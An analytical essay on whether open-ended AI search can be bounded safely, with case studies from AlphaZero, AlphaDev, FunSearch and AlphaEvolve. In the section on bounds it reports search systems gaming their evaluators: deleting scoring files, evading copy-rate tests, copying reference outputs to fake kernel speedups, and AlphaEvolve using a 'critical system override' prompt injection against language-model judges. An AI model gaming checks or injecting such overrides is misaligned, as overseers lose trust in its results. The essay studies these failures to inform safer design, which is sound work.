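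Self-play probably helped AlphaZero avoid the problem in the maze. If its designers had trained it to beat Stockfish from the start, it would have lost every game and had almost nothing to learn from. When it plays a copy of itself, one side wins unless the game is drawn, so even nearly random play shows which moves work slightly better. The objective stays the same but gets harder to meet as the opponent improves along with the player, and each version is a stepping stone to the next.

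Lehman and Stanley knew that competition between evolving opponents could work in this way, but warned that it often settles at a mediocre level, cycles without progress, or leaves one side so far ahead that neither can learn. AlphaZero avoided the last problem because its two sides were equally strong.

FunSearch had no opponent that kept improving, and most of its runs on the eight-dimensional cap set problem fell short of its record. Many runs may have reached dead ends, where small changes no longer raised the score, though very good programs may also be rare. FunSearch's islands keep its population of programs varied. Lehman and Stanley argue that such variety can reduce the problem of dead ends but doesn't remove it, because the score can still lead the search in the wrong direction.

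The results from formal domains do not weaken the stronger part of the case against objectives. A cap set with more points is plainly progress, and so is a program that wins more games. But nobody could have recognised a vacuum tube as progress towards an electronic computer before anyone had the idea of one.

### Exploring a space or changing it

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in new ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an accepted style or set of rules, and transformational creativity changes the rules so that people can have ideas that were impossible before.

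According to Boden, quoted in *Creativity identified with transformation*, an idea is radically original if the rules behind familiar ideas could not have produced it. Move 37 fails this test under the rules of Go because it was a legal move. But players also had rules about good play, including the proverb "the second line is the route to defeat." AlphaGo's games gave players a new corner sequence, the "giant crawl", in which a player crawls repeatedly along that line. The giant crawl looks much more like a transformation when judged by the players' rules.

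The same choice arises with AlphaDev. Its shortcut used ordinary processor instructions, but it broke the assumption behind sorting networks that every comparator must work for any pair of numbers it receives. AlphaDev searched within the space its designers had given it, but the result changed the range of solutions that specialists in sorting networks had in mind.

Some recent work on open-endedness sets a standard close to Boden's. *A Matter of Time* (2026) says that a system with fixed rules stays within a predefined space of possibilities, however many paths it takes through that space. The paper therefore counts a system as strongly open-ended only if it changes the rules that determine which states it can reach. AlphaZero, AlphaDev and FunSearch never did this. Zhu and Van Roy's row of switches wouldn't qualify either, although it is open-ended by their definition.

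### Was AlphaGo creative?

In *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Marta Halina thinks AlphaGo's play met the usual standard for a creative product, because its moves were novel, surprising and valuable. She then asks whether AlphaGo also solves problems the way creative animals do. Some ravens can get food hanging on a long string at the first attempt by pulling up some of the string, standing on it and pulling again. Psychologists who call this insight suggest that the raven first works through the actions in its head and that it understands general properties of objects.

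AlphaGo's tree search resembles the first of these abilities, since it tries out moves before playing one. AlphaGo has nothing like the second, because all its information is about Go. Halina concludes that AlphaGo is creative in a different way from animals, and that it may transform ideas about Go in ways that people cannot.

Other accounts of creativity ask for more than a good result:

- *Creativity and AI* reports that Boden links "real" creativity to autonomy, intention, values, emotion and consciousness. The paper objects that this takes human beings as the standard. Boden treats the question of whether computers could "really" be creative as philosophical rather than scientific.
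- Carl Hausman argued that nobody could predict a truly creative product from earlier events, even in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with Maria Kronfeldner's view, that creative things can have causes but can't come from copying or a mechanical routine.
- Sean Dorrance Kelly argued that creativity is in the eye of the beholder and that people are unlikely to see a machine's achievements as creative, according to the blog post *AI and creativity* (2019).

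Hausman's standard would exclude any program whose output follows from its code and inputs. It would also exclude people if prior causes fully explain what they do, so it doesn't single out AlphaGo. Kronfeldner's standard is harder to apply because AlphaGo Zero had no human games to copy, but its search is a mechanical procedure, even if its designers couldn't tell where it would lead. Kelly's prediction looks weak in this case, since Go professionals were among those who called AlphaGo's play creative.

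The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Beyond the AI paradox* objects more simply that move 37 was just an unexpected move from an algorithm built to maximise its chance of winning. That is accurate, but it doesn't settle the question, because a human player's best move is also an attempt to win.

### Who chose the problem?

For AlphaZero, AlphaDev and FunSearch, people supplied the problem, the rules, the score and the form in which the system wrote its answers. Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote in 1938 that "the formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution." Some other systems generate some of their own problems. POET, for example, evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that try to cross them.

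| System | What people fixed | What the system chose |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The game, the score and the encoding of moves | Its moves |
| AlphaDev | The task, the instructions and the reward | The instructions in each program |
| FunSearch | The problem, the score and most of the program | One function |
| AdA | The simulated world and a pool of 25 billion tasks | Which tasks to train on next |
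| POET | The features an obstacle course can have | New courses, and which agents to try on them |

The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes between choosing a problem from an existing list and thinking of a new one. AdA's training program chose from an existing list. POET went further by making small changes to its courses and keeping the new versions that separated strong agents from weak ones. It also moved agents between courses, and some eventually crossed courses that agents trained directly on them could not. But Hughes and colleagues expect POET's progress to level off once its agents can cross every course its format can describe.

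Researchers have continued to build systems of this type. *ROTATE* (2025) presents a method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, and argues in its appendix that the method meets the 2024 definition.

Generating harder problems doesn't guarantee interesting ones. Stanley and colleagues describe an earlier system that evolved mazes together with robots that solve them. They imagine that after a billion years it might produce mazes the size of the solar system and robots that could solve them, but they aren't sure this would be open-ended in the most ambitious sense.

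General language models could in principle choose from a much wider range of problems. Hughes and colleagues did not consider the models of 2024 open-ended, because the output of a model trained on fixed data eventually stops being new to an observer who has learned the same data. But they thought such a model might keep combining ideas in new ways if something outside it tested the results. Something close to this happened in 2026, when general models wrote proofs and Lean checked them, although people had posed the famous problems.

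*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) argues that a system can keep improving within a fixed language without ever becoming able to create a new one. It adds that every physical system is finite, so unlimited novelty would have to come from outside any single system. FunSearch's work on admissible sets fits this description on a small scale, since mathematicians, rather than FunSearch, built the new frame that led to the larger sets.

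## Did the boundaries hold, and did they limit the consequences?

The boundaries held when the evaluator was exact and covered everything its designers wanted. When it left out a requirement or only approximated one, searches often found solutions that scored well without meeting that requirement. Even a search that works as intended can find something dangerous, because limits on what it may propose don't control how people use the results.

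### Tests that ask for too little

AlphaZero could choose only legal moves, and AlphaDev's three-number programs had to sort every possible ordering. In both cases, the search could not get a perfect score by exploiting a loophole. AlphaDev's designers tested its decoding routine on 80 inputs, so the routine could pass every test and still fail on other inputs.

An exact test can also leave something out. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolutionary search. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested it on a sorting program, they checked that the program's output was in order but not that it contained the right numbers. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the test because it contained nothing out of order.

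*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects this story and 31 others from researchers who work with evolutionary search. In another GenProg experiment, programs scored higher the closer their output came to a target stored in text files. One program deleted the files, which left the scoring code with nothing to compare, so it gave perfect scores to that program and the rest of the population. Researchers noticed because many perfect solutions suddenly appeared, and when they read the programs, they found them clearly still broken.

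The empty list succeeded because of a gap in the evaluator. The deleted files show that a limit on outside access was missing, since a candidate program should never have been able to change the files used to score it. In both cases the researchers solved the problem by changing the score or forbidding the behaviour.

Legal moves in a board game can affect the computer that runs it. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One evolved program won many games by making moves extremely far away on the board. Its opponents enlarged their internal copies of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

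Charles Ofria had more trouble closing a gap. He studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Lehman and colleagues describe three attempts:

1. Ofria's system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates were steady at first, then rose. The test always used the same inputs, and mutants had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs.
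2. Ofria made the test inputs vary as they did in the main environment. Mutants then evolved that performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. A mutant that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing.
3. Ofria tracked copying rates in the main environment and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. This worked.

These organisms had no fixed goal beyond surviving and copying themselves, so Ofria was trying to limit a nearly open-ended search. The limit failed twice, but he could measure the failure and eventually fix it.

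The stories don't show how common such failures are, because the organisers picked the best from 90 submissions. Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between the score and the designer's intention is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people.

### AlphaEvolve and distances that were almost equal

AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs that search for mathematical examples, found more technical gaps. In one problem, Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance from it.

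Computers usually store distances as rounded numbers, so the first version of the scoring code treated distances as equal if they matched to high precision. AlphaEvolve then put many of the corners in almost the same place, as Tao (2025) recounts in *math discovery at scale*. If two corners are a billionth of a unit apart, their distances from any third corner differ by at most a billionth, so the code treats those distances as equal.

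Georgiev and colleagues used a score that penalized this trick. They scaled each polygon to the same overall width and divided its error by the square of its shortest side, so a polygon with a shortest side of 0.001 had a penalty a million times its error. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner had three others equally far from it, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but none in which every corner had four.

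A stricter evaluator didn't prevent discoveries. The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposed a route as a series of positions. If the evaluator had checked only those positions, a sofa could have passed through a wall between them, so the team counted only the parts that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve still came within 0.02% of the best possible area. In a three-dimensional version, it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier designs.

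The evaluator can also score only part of the task described in the instructions. In a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team told AlphaEvolve to find a method for square grids of every size, but scored it only on grids whose side was a perfect square, such as 16 or 25. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those, but the same program was right for only some of the other sizes.

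In one logic puzzle, a player could ask two yes-or-no questions of three guards, some of whom might lie, to find a door with $110 behind it. AlphaEvolve wrote the questions, and the evaluator used cheap language models to play the guards. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that would always have won the $110 if the guards had followed their rules. But the guards often misunderstood the complicated questions, so the strategy won only $83 on average.

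Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then switched to prompt injection, writing input that gets a language model to ignore its original instructions. In its final question, AlphaEvolve told the guard that a "critical system override" was in effect and that the guard must answer truthfully. This won $110 every time. The team could follow the change of approach because AlphaEvolve explained it in code comments.

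In a similar experiment, a language model answered questions about a hidden mathematical function. AlphaEvolve found ways to phrase its questions that made the model reveal the formula. Georgiev and colleagues stopped this by accepting only "yes" or "no" and treating any other reply as "yes". The model was a cheap one, and its answers were still often wrong.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which reports on other work with AlphaEvolve, gives the mathematician the job of designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics. Tao reports that this took considerable human effort, and he recommends exact arithmetic where possible and worst-case estimates elsewhere.

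### Programs that copied the answer

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that perform calculations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics chip. Sakana AI said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the usual ones in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library.

Outsiders examined the kernels and couldn't confirm the speedups. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, credits a Twitter user with noticing that some were bogus. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, an article on Hackster.

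*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes how such an exploit can work in KernelBench, a standard set of kernel-writing tasks. KernelBench ran the reference kernel before the new kernel, so the correct answer could still be in memory when the new kernel started. The new kernel could then copy that answer instead of calculating it, which would look like a huge speedup.

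KernelBench also accepted some kernels that gave wrong results when features such as the shape of the data changed, because its tests used random inputs but didn't vary those features.

Sakana AI's researchers later ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), they report that the speedups came largely from loopholes, and that some kernels that exploited them appeared to be 50 to 120 times as fast. They built a stricter set of tests, robust-kbench. According to Sakana AI's summary of the paper, the system still beat PyTorch on some practical tasks under the new tests, so it could also produce real improvements.

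Systems with wider access to a computer have the same problem. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models could cheat on 323 (16%) of 1,968 tasks designed to test general agents.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

A search can have a fully formal representation and still depend on things outside it. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used evolutionary search to design a circuit on a chip whose internal connections a computer could change. Each candidate was a list of 1,800 binary digits, which configured a block of 100 cells on the chip. The circuit had to distinguish a signal of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. Thompson tested every candidate on the real chip rather than in simulation.

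After several thousand generations, the search produced a circuit that worked. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held them at fixed values and watched the output. Most made no difference, but a few affected the output even though they had no connection leading to it. They may have influenced neighbouring cells through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects. The same design worked less well on another part of the chip.

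Thompson wanted evolution to use the chip's physical behaviour, and deliberately left out the clock that normally keeps a digital circuit in step. Even so, anyone reading the circuit diagram would have concluded that those cells did nothing. The 1,800 digits limited which configurations the search could try, but what each configuration did also depended on the piece of silicon.

In later experiments Thompson tested each candidate on several chips and at different temperatures, so designs that relied on one chip's peculiarities scored badly. AlphaDev also measured the speed of its sorting programs on physical processors, but a separate test decided whether they were correct. A quirk of one processor could make a program look faster than it was, but couldn't get an incorrect one accepted.

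### Legal moves that beat superhuman Go programs

Go has an exact evaluator, but programs that play badly by ordinary standards have beaten KataGo using legal moves.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, to beat one particular version of KataGo. Unlike in self-play, where both sides learn, KataGo stayed fixed while the adversary learned. The adversary could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead.

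One adversary exploited the computer scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, in positions that those rules count as a win for the adversary but human players would give to KataGo. The researchers patched this weakness by hand.

Another adversary discovered the "cyclic attack", which doesn't depend on the scoring rules and proved much harder to fix. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time and loses the whole ring. Amateurs can easily learn to see the threat, and a human expert has reproduced the attack.

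The adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against a 2022 version of KataGo that simulated 4,096 lines of play per move. KataGo needs only about 64 simulations per move to play at a superhuman level, according to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In that paper, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences.

KataGo's developer had already begun using the first. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games started from positions based on the attack. The original adversary then won only 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo played with almost no search, and none of 400 when KataGo searched more. But further training produced new adversaries that won again. One used a different method, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its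 network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat the earlier adversaries almost every time, but not the last one or a new one trained separately.

| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
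| May 2023, trained on example positions | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more examples | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more examples | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, examples of both newer attacks added | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
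| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched more. But attacking still took much less computing than defending. The new adversary in the last row used less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the version it beat.

The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer. Cyclic attacks also beat this version, so the original design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistakes.

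The latest version tested was from May 2024, so the win rates don't apply to later versions. KataGo's developer has added newly discovered attacks to its training before, and may have done the same with these. But each repaired version that the researchers tested lost to a retrained adversary, which is a reason to doubt that the problem has gone away. Shin Jin-seo's victory over KataGo in July 2026 doesn't show whether it has, because he received a two-stone handicap and won with deeply prepared play. It does suggest that KataGo is still very hard for the best human player to beat by ordinary means.

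The attacks stayed within the rules of Go, so the boundary held. An exact evaluator ensures that every win is valid under the written rules, but not that a program trained on those wins will play well in positions it has rarely seen.

### The same search with one score reversed

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes the clearest example of a search that worked as intended and produced something dangerous. Their company used a program to design medicines. The program proposes molecules, and other models predict their properties. Normally, a molecule loses points if the models predict that it will be toxic. For a conference on how new technology might affect chemical weapons, the researchers made predicted toxicity earn points instead.

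In less than six hours, the program proposed about 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold. They included known chemical weapons as well as new molecules that the models predicted would be highly toxic.

The researchers didn't make or test any of the molecules. Some predictions were probably wrong, and some of the molecules may be impossible or very difficult to make, so 40,000 is not a count of usable poisons. But the list included known weapons, which suggests that the search was finding dangerous substances.

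No boundary failed in this experiment. The program still searched only for molecules and followed the score it was given. Its usual score had kept it away from toxic molecules, but anyone who could edit the score could remove that protection. A smaller search space would have helped only if it excluded the dangerous molecules, which could be difficult because medicines and poisons can be chemically similar.

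AlphaZero's discoveries are harmless for a different reason. A surprising chess move has almost no use outside chess. AlphaDev's search was about as tightly confined as AlphaZero's, but its sorting programs went into a library with millions of users. How far a result can spread depends on its subject and who adopts it, and the limits on the search are a poor guide to either.

### A correct attack on lattice cryptography

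In November 2026, Anthropic published mathematical results about encryption that its unreleased Claude models had found, as Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. Lean had checked the proofs. The most prominent result is a new way for a quantum computer to attack some forms of lattice cryptography, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers.

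Many lattice systems hide secret numbers in equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret numbers are 2 and 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 17. Then 3 × 2 + 5 × 5 is 31, which reduces to 14, but the published equation might give 15. With only two unknowns, an attacker could try all 289 pairs and see which one nearly fits a whole set of such equations. With hundreds of unknowns, there are far too many combinations to try, and the small errors prevent ordinary algebra from working. The main US standards save time and space by using structured lattices, whose equations follow a repeating algebraic pattern that the new attack exploits.

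The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, assessed the results. For a fixed number of structured blocks, each of size *n*, the attack takes about n^(C log n) steps for some constant *C*. This quasi-polynomial running time grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, but eventually much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ.

The two US standards that the panel considered, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, keep *n* at 256. Their stronger versions use more blocks instead of larger ones. The attack has an advantage only as *n* grows, so it has little bearing on these standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even their smallest versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The best earlier attacks need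 vastly less computation but are still far from practical.

CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It recommends that organisations keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. It also recommends using the highest security level an application can support and designing systems so that encryption methods are easy to replace.

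The US standards agency NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards. Its statement gives no technical detail and doesn't name any algorithms, as Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, so CIRG's published reasoning is the better evidence. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda agrees that the result is "completely theoretical". In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) also finds it reassuring, because AI companies are evidently examining the standards and this is the best attack they have found, but that holds only if they have published their best attacks.

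The AI companies have not published everything. On 2 December US officials said that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). Soghoian stresses that these discoveries are separate from the lattice papers. Officials have not named the affected systems. Valsorda infers from the officials' advice that one common family, 256-bit elliptic curves, is probably weaker than people thought, and that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are not affected. Only a small group knows how the companies made these discoveries, so the discoveries are not evidence about confined searches.

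Anthropic's published lattice results included both a proof that an attack works and a proof that a system is secure, and Lean checks both kinds of proof in the same way. CIRG says that some of the other findings strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but lack the pattern that the attack exploits. The attack is harmless for now because it is so slow, but that slowness comes from the mathematics, and no one could have arranged it in advance. Anthropic did arrange for several members of the panel to see the results two weeks before everyone else.

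## Do these cases show that open-ended search can be bounded without losing its point?

These cases show that a tightly bounded search can still surprise people. But AlphaZero, AlphaDev and FunSearch had fixed objectives, and their designers chose the bounds to make the work manageable, not to keep the search away from danger. A few studies have compared looser and tighter constraints, and some found that constraints helped, but none tested a strict safety limit on an open-ended search.

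### From chess and sorting to open-ended search

The argument from narrow cases has four steps:

1. AlphaZero, AlphaDev and FunSearch worked within tight bounds.
2. They found things that their designers had not planned and experts had not expected.
3. So bounds do not always prevent innovation.
4. So people can bound open-ended search for safety and still get the innovation they want from it.

Both premises are true, although FunSearch's tightest bound was its evaluator and many of AlphaZero's ideas were familiar ones used more boldly. The third step follows from these premises because one real discovery within bounds is enough to support it.

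These cases alone don't show that open-ended search can be bounded without losing its point. They involve searches with one fixed objective, which open-ended search lacks, and bounds that save effort rather than prevent harm. Even if bounds don't always rule out surprising discoveries, they may still rule out the particular innovations people want. The argument needs the further premise that these differences don't matter.

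The weaker conclusion that some open-ended search could be both safe and inventive is easier to accept, but it is little help to a designer whose project depends on ideas that the bounds exclude.

### Why indirect control is a problem

Ecoffet and colleagues expect safety to be harder in open-ended search because designers influence the results only indirectly. They distinguish between what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents try to do. For example, evolution rewards survival and reproduction, and it gave people hunger, which helped their ancestors survive. But in rich countries, more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

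AlphaZero's designers wanted it to win, rewarded it for winning, and got a program that picks winning moves, so the goal, the reward and the behavior nearly match. In an open-ended search, the designer sets the starting conditions, and a small change to them can have large effects much later. Ecoffet and colleagues also think such systems may have large-scale regularities that designers could learn to use.

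They add that a designer may want agents to develop goals beyond those the search rewarded. People value creativity, love and justice, and would lose much of all three if they organised society purely to maximise reproduction. Holding agents strictly to the original reward could therefore remove some of the best results.

Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and restricts what they tell each other. The directed society seems likely to progress much more slowly, but the free one may spread better ways to make biological or nuclear weapons.

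The comparison is a metaphor, and the narrow cases don't fit either society well. AlphaZero's designers chose its goal, as the central agency would, but let it find its own way to win. The agency does more damage because it also controls how the goal is pursued.

Attempts to steer biological evolution have had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and made foxes tame in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Part of the difference may be that breeders choose the parents in every generation, while nobody could control the toads after their release.

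Ecoffet and colleagues write that much of the existing evidence on creativity and control is "not amenable to conclusive interpretations".

### Closing off part of the space

On the hopeful view, a search barred from part of its space can still explore the rest openly. Zhu and Van Roy's endless row of switches is a simple example. If a rule forbids every second switch, the remaining row is still endless and about 16% of its switches are still worth turning on, so the problem stays open-ended by their definition.

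However, the switches are independent of one another, even though discoveries often build on each other. If the search can reach a harmless discovery only by first making a forbidden one, it will make neither.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the latest version of their paper on open-ended AI, suggest several ways to constrain exploration:

- **Distance limits** keep the search within a distance ε of behaviour that people know to be safe. Suppose a robot walks safely at 1 metre a second and ε is 0.2. It may try 1.2 metres a second, and if the designers add each safe speed to the known set, it can gradually go much faster. It can't jump across a dangerous range to a safe one beyond.
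- **Complexity budgets** limit how much more complex or unfamiliar each product may be than the one before, so that people can keep up with the results.
- **Fixed rules** forbid certain things in all circumstances. A language model could judge whether a proposal breaks a rule. Sheth and colleagues accept that no list of rules will cover every kind of unsafe behaviour.

The narrow cases support bounding a search with fixed rules much better than they support limiting how far it can depart from human practice. The rules of Go forbid some moves and allow all the others, however strange. AlphaGo's Move 37 was legal but very unlike human play, so a limit on distance from human play could have excluded it.

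### Must safety cost speed or novelty?

Sheth and colleagues also claim that open-ended systems can't improve any two of safety, speed and novelty without making the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, a system of AI agents that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. Its public registry grew to more than 5,400 skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. OpenClaw is a good example of growth outpacing safety, but it doesn't show that the two must conflict.

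A bound only removes options, so the best candidate inside it can't be better than the best in the whole space. But a search tests only a tiny part of a large space, so a bound can improve what the search finds in the time available.

How much a bound hurts a search depends less on how many candidates it removes than on whether the dangerous candidates are also the promising ones. Suppose a space has 1,000 candidates, ten of them good, and the search tries them at random, so each try has a 1% chance of success. If a safety rule bans 900 candidates, including two good ones, the chance rises to 8%. If it bans only 100, including nine good ones, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

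Some researchers expect groups of agents to become cooperative without outside control, but Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a long, loosely constrained one. They agree with others who value open-ended search as a safety tool because it can generate varied tests that expose an AI system's weaknesses, but say that the same creativity can produce failures that are harder to predict.

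Sceptics say constraints on open-ended systems will either fail or be so restrictive that they remove the benefits. Sheth and colleagues respond that they want early safety analysis rather than broad limits on development. This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that any of the proposed constraints will work. *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, a summary from ELLIS Institute Tübingen, where one of the researchers works, also warns that very tight constraints may limit the creativity that makes open-ended AI valuable.

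### A selected sample of successes

People mostly hear about the searches that worked, and the designers chose problems that suited their systems. Even then, very few of FunSearch's runs found its record cap set. Sheth and colleagues cite FunSearch as an example of how much computation such searches can take, because it needed about a million iterations to find a useful rule for packing bins.

Selection for success makes the famous cases a poor guide to how often a bounded search will succeed, though it doesn't weaken the claim that innovation within bounds is possible. AlphaEvolve's mixed record on 67 problems is a better guide because Georgiev and colleagues also reported the failures.

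A search may fail because there is nothing better to find, as with AlphaDev's program for sorting four numbers, rather than because its bounds were too tight.

### Bounds that save effort and bounds that prevent harm

AlphaDev's designers excluded illegal instructions and duplicate programs, and FunSearch's designers wrote the routine code themselves. Both teams mostly removed options they expected to be useless. But a safety bound has to exclude dangerous options even when they are promising. For example, a rule that excludes every molecule resembling a poison could exclude good medicines.

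The best reply is that dangerous candidates are often useless. A delivery robot that keeps falling downstairs is unsafe and also bad at deliveries. Urbina and colleagues' usual penalty for predicted toxicity also steered their program towards better medicines. The overlap between danger and uselessness will vary by subject, and we can't judge it from chess or sorting because almost nothing in those search spaces is dangerous.

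### Harm has no exact evaluator

A computer can check a cap set exactly. It can't check in the same way whether a new chemical or piece of software will hurt someone, because that depends on what people do with it. Sheth and colleagues define the risk of a future product A as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

Here h(A) is the harm the product causes, M_t is an observer's model of the system at time t, and E is the expected value. The product counts as acceptably safe if R_t(A) is at most a chosen threshold ε.

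This is only an estimate based on what the observer has seen so far, so a search that keeps producing unfamiliar things keeps moving into areas where the estimate is least reliable. A later product can exceed the threshold even if earlier ones passed the test. Language models could judge the results, but a search can find ways to trick them, as AlphaEvolve did in its logic puzzle.

A safety test doesn't have to be exact, as long as it never passes anything unsafe. AlphaEvolve's evaluator for the moving sofa problem could undervalue a good sofa but could not approve an impossible one, and the search still came very close to the best area. Designers could similarly reject any program unless they can prove it leaves certain files alone.

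This works when the harm has a formal definition that a computer can check. Nobody has such a definition for all the ways people might misuse a discovery, so a test that required proof of harmlessness would reject almost everything new. Sheth and colleagues also suggest running systems in closed environments and limiting their real-world actions while researchers develop better tests. These limits can stop a search from doing damage directly, but they don't control what people do with the results.

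### Ideas that cross domains

Hughes and colleagues say that self-play in one game can't by itself combine insights from different fields. People may want open-ended search to do this, and confining it to one domain would then defeat that purpose, even if it still produced many surprises there.

But a formal domain can be very broad. Lean can check proofs from almost any branch of mathematics, including proofs that combine several branches. People can also carry a result from one search to another, as FunSearch's team did with the symmetry they noticed.

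This reply is strong for mathematics but weaker for fields such as biology and engineering, which depend on experiments whose results nobody can derive from written rules alone. A generator with enough knowledge to connect many fields may also need safety limits of its own, whatever test its results must pass.

### What happens when researchers change the bounds?

Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment gives some direct evidence, because their novelty search was far more useful when a wall enclosed the maze. The wall was meant to keep robots near the problem, though, not to prevent harm.

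In *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals*, Duston, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the constraints on a search for formulas used to calculate a molecule's energy. Chemists often calculate this energy from the distribution of the molecule's electrons, but they don't know the exact formula for one part of it and have to approximate that part. Language models proposed new approximations over about 400 rounds, starting from one of the best human-designed formulas.

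Three of the constraints came from physics. For example, swapping the labels of the two kinds of electron spin must not change the energy. Another constraint required the formula to give stable results when the computer used a finer grid of points. Each violation multiplied a formula's score by 0.9, which would have cancelled the best formula's entire improvement during the search.

| Constraints enforced | Error of the best formula, in kcal/mol | Improvement on the human-designed formula | Constraints it broke |
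|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.81 | 6.6% | All four |
| Physics | 3.70 | 9.1% | Grid stability |
| Physics and grid stability | 3.83 | 5.9% | None |

The best formula was more accurate with the physical constraints and slightly less accurate when the grid constraint was added. This compares only one formula from each setting, so luck may explain some of the differences. The comparison also doesn't measure novelty, and the constraints excluded bad physics rather than dangerous chemistry. Still, the unconstrained search relied on tricks, such as a term that changed sign when the spin labels were swapped.

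Constraints did not rule out every way to score well without finding a better formula. In a version of the search with less variety, Duston and colleagues found a formula in which 61 of the 65 adjustable numbers were copied from its parent formula and only the other four were tuned. It had the lowest error of any formula on the data that guided the search, but did worse than the original human formula on new data.

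Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, came closer to testing a safety limit. They trained simulated agents to discover many ways of moving around a room, with no task to complete. The reward was

r = α · r_human + r_diversity

where r_diversity rewards varied movement, r_human rewards behaviour that people prefer, and α sets how much their preferences count. In a circular room with four hazardous areas, agents with α at zero went everywhere, including the hazards. As α increased, they avoided more of the hazards but also covered less of the room.

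The loss of variety had little effect on a later task. A controller using the safer skills reached 98.5% of randomly chosen goals, compared with 99.5% for skills learned without human preferences, and the hazard penalty fell from 12.0 to 6.7. Another method that put human preferences first and added variety afterwards lowered the penalty to 3.9 but reached only 68.9% of the goals.

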